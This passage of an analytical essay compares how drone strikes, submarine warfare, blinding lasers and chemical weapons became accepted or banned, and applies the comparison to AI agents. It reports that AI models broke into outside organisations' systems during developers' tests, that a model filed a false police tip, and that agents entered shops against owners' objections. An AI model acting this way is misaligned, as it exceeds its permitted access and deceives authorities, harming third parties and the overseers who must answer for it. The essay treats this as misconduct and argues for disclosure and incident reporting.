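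Agents make this disagreement more pressing because they can carry out many small intrusions with little effort. A thousand minor break-ins might each fall below the British threshold even if together they expose a country's whole administration. An agent may also stray into systems in a country its operators did not mean to target. A state cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software, because it is responsible for its agencies' conduct even when they exceed their instructions.

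Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, so if any of the 19 attempts in its tests reached a computer abroad, another government could ask whether Britain had violated its sovereignty. On the British view of the law, it probably had not. But the incident is poor evidence for that view, because Britain never claimed a right to make the attempts.

Automated defence also makes it harder for states to respond lawfully to cyber operations. A state that suffers an unlawful cyber operation may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make the responsible state stop. They must be proportionate and directed at that state, and the injured state must normally first demand that the conduct end, unless it has to act urgently to protect its rights. A government needs no such justification to run software that blocks traffic on its own network. But software that strikes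 back within seconds might damage a hospital server in a neutral country, because attackers often route their operations through other people's computers. The state bears the legal risk of misidentifying the attacker, and such a fast response leaves very little time to check.

Because most states keep such operations secret, even frequent espionage or counterattacks by AI agents will do little to settle these questions.

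### Accepted or only unpunished

Conduct can go unpunished because nobody detects it, no law clearly covers it, or the victims choose not to sue. Like governments' silence about drone strikes, a lack of punishment does not by itself show acceptance.

| Conduct | Reaction so far | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Customers shop with an AI agent | Courts worry about punishing users, and companies keep releasing agents | Increasingly accepted |
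| Agents enter a store after its owner objects | Amazon has sued Perplexity and blocked Muse | Disputed, with contract claims undecided |
| Models break into outside systems during tests | Developers call it misconduct, and two victims learned of it only when Anthropic told them | Unpunished |
| A model files a false police tip | The police protested | Unpunished |
| AI prescribes acne treatment in Utah | The state gave permission with conditions | Accepted within the pilot's limits |
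| States spy with AI agents | Governments disagree about the law and keep operations secret | Unsettled |

The difference between shopping with an agent and shopping with one against the shop owner's wishes is easy to overlook in practice. If millions of customers come to rely on agents, a shop that blocks them will look unreasonable, and the shop will probably become the side that has to justify itself. That has not happened yet. Amazon was willing to turn away customers of a company as large as Meta, and the Ninth Circuit expressly preserved Amazon's right to set terms.

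Companies may be creating a standard for what a developer does after an intrusion, though they have not defended the intrusions as their right. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic then encouraged other laboratories to do the same. The Philadelphia police objected to the delay as well as the false tip, which suggests that outsiders already expect prompt notice. Even if no statute required disclosure, a developer that found such an intrusion in 2027 and kept quiet would have to explain its silence, which it might not have had to do two years earlier.

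## What the drone record and earlier weapons suggest about AI agents

AI developers may keep reporting break-ins by their models, or they may come to treat them as a routine part of testing. The drone record alone is a weak basis for predicting which they will do, because one powerful state carried out most of the strikes and wrote most of the justifications. Earlier weapons provide more cases to compare. In their study of autonomous weapons, Bode and Huelss point out that states regulated submarines and chemical weapons after using them in war, but banned blinding lasers before using them.

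### Submarines and the meaning of "merchant vessel"

Under the London Protocol of 1936, a warship could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. The only exceptions were ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. The rule covered submarines as well as surface ships, and Britain, Germany and the United States had all accepted it.

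During the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all abandoned the rule against submarines attacking merchant ships without warning. On 17 October 1939 Germany ordered its submarines to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning. In the spring of 1940 British submarines had orders to sink every ship they met at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States began unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific on the day it entered the war.

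After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, argued that British merchant ships no longer counted as "merchant vessels", a term the Protocol did not define. They carried guns and radioed a report of every submarine they saw, which could bring aircraft within minutes. Kranzbühler gave the example of a large, fast ship escorted by a slow trawler with two guns. A submarine could sink the ship without warning because it had an armed escort. If the owners moved the guns onto the ship itself, it would be more dangerous, yet on the prosecution's view the submarine would have to surface and order it to stop.

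The tribunal accepted the argument for armed British merchant ships and did not hold Dönitz guilty for attacking them. It rejected the argument for neutral ships, which Germany had sunk without warning inside large danger zones. Those attacks broke the Protocol, but the tribunal did not base any of his sentence on them, because Britain and the United States had fought in a similar way. The campaign therefore changed how lawyers read the rule for armed merchant ships but not for neutral ships.

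The Protocol failed largely because obeying it was dangerous, since a single shell could destroy a submarine that surfaced to give a warning. The Canadian military lawyer Fenrick adds in *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper* that the rule mostly benefited countries with strong surface fleets, above all Britain, and that a law of war works only if it benefits both sides roughly equally. He also cites the historian J. E. Talbott, who thinks the US Navy had settled on unrestricted warfare some time before Pearl Harbor, once it had built long-range submarines suited to it. Officially, the American campaign was a reprisal. Kranzbühler had noticed this pattern in the First World War, when both sides introduced danger zones as reprisals and later used them without that excuse.

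The Protocol still binds 51 states, but the American reading of it has become much looser. In 1946 the tribunal held that a commander who could not rescue a merchant ship's crew was not allowed to sink the ship. The American naval services' 2022 legal handbook (U.S. Marine Corps *MCTP 11-10B*) lets a submarine sink some merchant ships that help sustain the enemy's war. The submarine need not secure the crew's safety first if doing so would put it in imminent danger or prevent it from completing its mission. Since the mission may be to sink such ships, the exception could cover most attacks.

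One part of the law, the ban on attacking shipwrecked survivors, did not change. Fenrick describes several wartime attacks on survivors, by the Allies as well as their enemies, but notes that nobody has suggested the law should permit them. The second American strike on the alleged drug boat in September 2025 raised the same issue.

### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, and a few that wanted them objected. On 13 October 1995 states nevertheless banned lasers designed to blind, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 members of the same convention failed to agree on treaty negotiations over autonomous weapons.

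In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) describes the campaign to ban these weapons, which she worked on as a lawyer for the Red Cross. The Red Cross held four expert meetings on how lasers damage the eye and how blindness compares with other war injuries. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban and only the United States opposed any ban. Then two portable weapons came close to sale. A Chinese company advertised a laser that could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind someone a kilometre away.

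The news unsettled governments that had assumed the problem was decades away. Human Rights Watch reported on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September the Pentagon said it would support a ban, and in October it cancelled the rifle-mounted laser. The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, according to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

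Delegates made the ban on blinding laser weapons easy to accept by keeping it narrow. It covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they have other functions. Armed forces kept their lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling optical equipment. Delegates also left out a ban on production, which would have required inspections.

The ban on blinding lasers required almost no change in military practice. Britain had put dazzling lasers on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrawn them, but no army relied on blinding its enemies. Rich countries also expected any advantage from the weapons to be brief. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written in 2015 to promote a similar ban on autonomous weapons, recalls warnings that a blinding laser would cost no more than a rifle and would soon reach terrorists and repressive governments.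 It reports that nobody had used such weapons in armed conflict, even in states outside the protocol.

The comparison with autonomous weapons was stronger in 2015, when Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Campaigners now have to persuade armed forces to give up equipment they already use.

### Chemical weapons

Several governments have broken the ban on chemical weapons without changing what it prohibits. Iraq used gas in the 1980s, and other governments largely ignored it. Duck of Minerva's *taboo or not taboo 2* (2013) points out that the reaction to Syria's use in 2013 was far stronger. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that year but later attacked with chlorine, the first documented use of chemical weapons by a member of the convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *Responses to Violations of the Norm Against Chemical Weapons*.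 In late 2017 Russia vetoed extending a UN investigation.

Those who used chemical weapons did not claim a right to use them. Good Authority, a political science site, observed during the Syrian war that no party had admitted using such weapons and that nobody disputed the need for a norm against them. A government that denies a gas attack offers no new interpretation of the norm that others could accept. American officials, by contrast, published reasons for interpreting "imminent" more broadly, and two allies adopted them.

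Fear of retaliation does not fully explain why most armies have avoided gas. Price and Tannenwald, in *The Culture of National Security* (1996), note that the United States did not use it against Japan in the Second World War, although Japan could not have retaliated with gas. Destroying stockpiles has since made the ban harder to abandon. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed more than 98 per cent of their declared stocks by 2021, according to the Arms Control Association (2021), and the United States destroyed its last in 2023.

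The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) argues that the norm against using chemical weapons is weakening, and cites Syria's attacks and Russia's and North Korea's use of poisons in assassinations. There is good evidence that enforcement has weakened. According to War on the Rocks, the organisation that monitors the Chemical Weapons Convention quickly sent inspectors when Britain asked about the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, but did nothing about alleged attacks by Sudan. Victims without powerful allies therefore have less protection in practice. The rule itself would be changing if governments began to defend such attacks as lawful, but so far they have denied carrying them out.

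### Six conditions that favour normalization

Together with the drone record, these cases suggest six conditions that make it easier for contested conduct to become ordinary:

- An elastic legal term. Lawyers could widen "merchant vessel" and "imminent", but it is much harder to describe a gas attack as something else.
- Few and powerful users. The United States carried out most of the early drone strikes, and governments that depended on it were reluctant to object.
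- Low cost to the user. Drones put no crew in danger. Submarines did, but following the Protocol would have endangered their crews even more.
- Weak or silent victims. Sudan's alleged victims got no inspection, while Britain got one promptly.
- Secret or unreviewable justifications. Outsiders could not check the intelligence behind a drone strike, so they could seldom show that a particular claim was false.
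- A blocked treaty forum. If one state can prevent new rules, conduct continues under the old ones.

These conditions come from four cases and are not a measured model. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and the four cases cover at most four of them. All four are famous disputes with known outcomes, which makes it easy to find a pattern in hindsight.

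Two of the cases do not fit this pattern well. Blinding lasers were cheap, had powerful potential users and were restricted only by a vague general rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, yet states banned them in 1995. Chemical attacks have often had weak victims and a divided Security Council, but they have not led states to claim a right to use chemical weapons. These cases suggest that it also matters a great deal whether armed forces already depend on the conduct and whether anyone openly defends it.

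Secrecy helps officials continue a practice but keeps it from becoming customary law, so the table covers only whether conduct is likely to become ordinary.

| Condition | Wider reading of imminence | Wider reading of direct participation | Quick approval of AI-proposed targets | Break-ins by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic term | Yes, timing became one factor among several | Partly, experts dispute what is "direct" | Yes, nobody has defined adequate human judgment | Partly, "authorization" is vague but a break-in is usually obvious |
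| Few, powerful users | Yes | Yes, mainly the United States | Partly, many armed forces are adopting the software | Partly, few companies build the best models but many use them |
| Low cost to the user | Yes for drone strikes, no for the war on Iran | Yes | Yes, it saves time and staff | Partly, companies risk lawsuits and lost trust |
| Weak or silent victims | Often | Often, though France and Colombia protested over the boats | Yes, victims rarely know whether AI played a part | Mixed, some never notice and others can sue |
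| Secret justification | Partly, the criteria are public but the evidence is not | Yes for the boat strikes | Yes, armed forces publish no review times | Partly, companies choose what to disclose |
| Blocked forum | Yes, the Security Council | No negotiations under way | Yes, and the talks may not even cover such software | No, legislatures and courts can act |

Quick approval of AI-proposed targets meets the most conditions, and armed forces increasingly depend on the software that makes it possible. Break-ins by AI agents meet the fewest. The agents' developers have also called these break-ins misconduct, and nobody defends them as a right. In that important respect, they are more like chemical attacks than drone strikes.

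### How AI agents differ from drones

Agents are spreading much faster than drones did. The United States took 14 years from the first known drone strike on a chosen individual to publish its list of factors for judging imminence. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and an appeals court ruled nine months later, but by then many people were already shopping with agents. This speed mostly favours normalization, because people form habits before anyone has measured the harm. But accidents also come to light sooner, while companies can still change their methods cheaply.

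Many private companies and customers use AI agents, whereas only states could carry out the drone strikes. This slows change in international law, where companies' conduct has no direct weight, but may speed it up in domestic courts, where it does. Those who object to agents are also often more powerful than those who objected to drone strikes. Amazon can block an agent within hours and pay for years of litigation, which the relatives of someone killed by a drone generally could not do.

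An agent can also break into a computer without anyone intending it to. This protects the existing rule, because no official has to justify having authorised the act, but it also makes punishment difficult. Bode and Huelss describe the same problem for autonomous weapons, drawing on legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu's distinction between causing harm and failing at one's job. A programmer might do everything the job requires and the weapon might still kill unlawfully, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for the deaths. Negligence law partly addresses this problem for civilian agents. If companies face no penalty, repeated accidents may come to seem normal, as damaged seals did at NASA.

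Of the differences between weapons and AI agents, the role of domestic courts makes it hardest for standards to change silently. Governments rarely have to defend a use of force before a judge, but a company with a complaint about an agent can demand a ruling. Courts can also speed up acceptance, because one favourable decision may protect a product with millions of users. The outcome depends partly on which case comes first, since a judge will probably be more sympathetic to an agent that buys soap for a shopper than to one that deletes a stranger's records.

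These differences shrink when states themselves use AI agents. If an intelligence service sends AI agents into foreign networks, the user is powerful, the operation is secret and the victim may never find out. The drone record is a better guide to such operations than to the use of agents for shopping or software testing.

Bode and Huelss doubt that the public will accept autonomous weapons as AI becomes familiar in daily life, as some defenders of the weapons expect. They point out that opposition to facial recognition grew as its use spread, and they quote an expert's observation that people who use laser pointers in presentations are no more likely to accept blinding lasers. The popularity of shopping agents is equally weak evidence that people will accept agents that choose whom to attack.

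### Four forecasts

The percentages below are rough judgments informed by the cases, and each forecast applies only if its condition holds.

If armed forces keep using AI to propose targets on the scale of the Iran war, there is about an 80 per cent chance that no government will have publicly defended approval within a few seconds as enough human control over attacks on people by the end of 2028. This forecast excludes air defence, where governments already accept very short decisions. Evidence could appear in military manuals, official replies to inquiries such as the one into Minab, and statements at the talks in Geneva. An official claim that such quick approval satisfies the law would refute the forecast, and would resemble the reinterpretation of "merchant vessel". There is perhaps a 15 per cent chance that a government using the software will publicly reject quick approval, for example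 by publishing a minimum review time. Most governments will probably keep promising human judgment without specifying how long a review should take.

If Russia and the United States keep their present positions, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the weapons convention will have no binding protocol on autonomous weapons by the end of 2028. The experts drafting a text will recommend its legal form only at the end of that period, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Positions can change quickly, as when the United States went from sole opponent of the laser ban to supporter in under eight months. But a binding protocol on autonomous weapons would also require Russia to change its position, and both countries would have to restrict weapons of growing military value.

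If another leading American developer discovers in 2027 that its model broke into an outside organisation's systems during a test, there is about a 70 per cent chance that it will disclose the break-in within 90 days and describe it as a failure. A dated incident report would confirm this forecast. A leak or court filing that showed a longer silence would refute it, as would a developer's claim that safety testing entitled it to enter. The forecast is easier to confirm than to refute because successful concealment would leave no trace.

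If American courts decide Amazon's contract claim against Perplexity, or a similar case, by the end of 2028, it is about 70 per cent likely that at least one will have enforced a website's clear terms against an agent's provider or user. The main reason to expect this is LinkedIn's eventual win against hiQ. The forecast would be wrong if the courts held that a customer's permission outweighs the website owner's refusal. The drone record is of little help here because the result depends on American contract law.

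### What can interrupt the process

Protest is most effective when objectors make it early and say which rule the conduct breaks. The muted reaction to Iraq's gas attacks and the strong reaction to Syria's in 2013 show the difference protest can make. Syria still continued to use chlorine, which Good Authority attributes partly to the weak response to the first chlorine attacks, so one protest is seldom enough if the conduct continues. In disputes over civilian agents, a website owner's explicit refusal has a similar effect, because the agent's provider can no longer claim to have assumed that the agent was welcome.

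When a government publishes its legal reasoning, critics can reject specific claims. They could check the State Department's April 2026 statement on Iran against earlier American documents, but they cannot do the same with the secret opinion on the boat strikes. Publication can also spread a permissive view of the law. Britain and Australia found it easier to adopt a flexible test of imminence because the criteria were already in print.

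Weapons reviews are supposed to stop unlawful weapons before anyone uses them. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States, which has not joined that protocol, runs its own reviews, but they failed to stop the rifle-mounted laser. Doswald-Beck's account indicates that an Army legal review in September 1994 did not exclude using the laser to blind people, and that only the change of policy a year later stopped it.

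American weapons reviews also fit AI software poorly. Under the 2022 handbook, they cover weapons meant to injure, damage or disable, along with the components needed to operate them. A program that ranks targets does not injure anyone directly, so lawyers could argue over whether the reviews cover it. Because the reviews take place before development and production, they would miss a later update to the model or a commander's decision to give officers 20 seconds per target.

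Courts often rule late. The Nuremberg tribunal ruled on submarine warfare after the war and declined to punish conduct the Allies had also engaged in. Israel's Supreme Court ruled on targeted killings in 2006, while they were still going on. It refused to ban them outright but required reliable information, arrest where possible and an independent investigation afterwards. In the United States, a judge dismissed the first lawsuit over the targeting of Anwar al-Awlaki while he was still alive, and no court ruled on whether the government could lawfully kill him. Cases about civilian AI agents have better prospects because companies' server logs are usually easier to obtain than military intelligence.

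An expiry date forces supporters of a practice to defend it again. In June 2015 the legal authority behind the US government's bulk collection of phone records expired, and the next day Congress passed a replacement that ended bulk collection. The 60-day limit on hostilities that Congress has not approved did little to restrain the boat strikes, because the administration decided that the limit did not apply. An expiry date is therefore weak if the people it restrains can decide whether it applies. A regulator that allows an agent to prescribe drugs or move money could avoid this problem by making the permission lapse on a fixed day unless the company produces its error records.

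Incident reporting works best when organisations share their near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach, but no warning about it had reached the TWA crew. In 1976 NASA started a confidential reporting system for American aviation. The system gives people who report their own unintentional mistakes some protection from penalties.

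The analyst who noticed the changes at the Minab school had no comparable way to warn the people who kept the target database. AI developers did better after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, but Anthropic's search of its own records was voluntary and at first missed one intrusion. Through a shared system, every developer could learn what to look for, even when a model's attempt to break in had failed.
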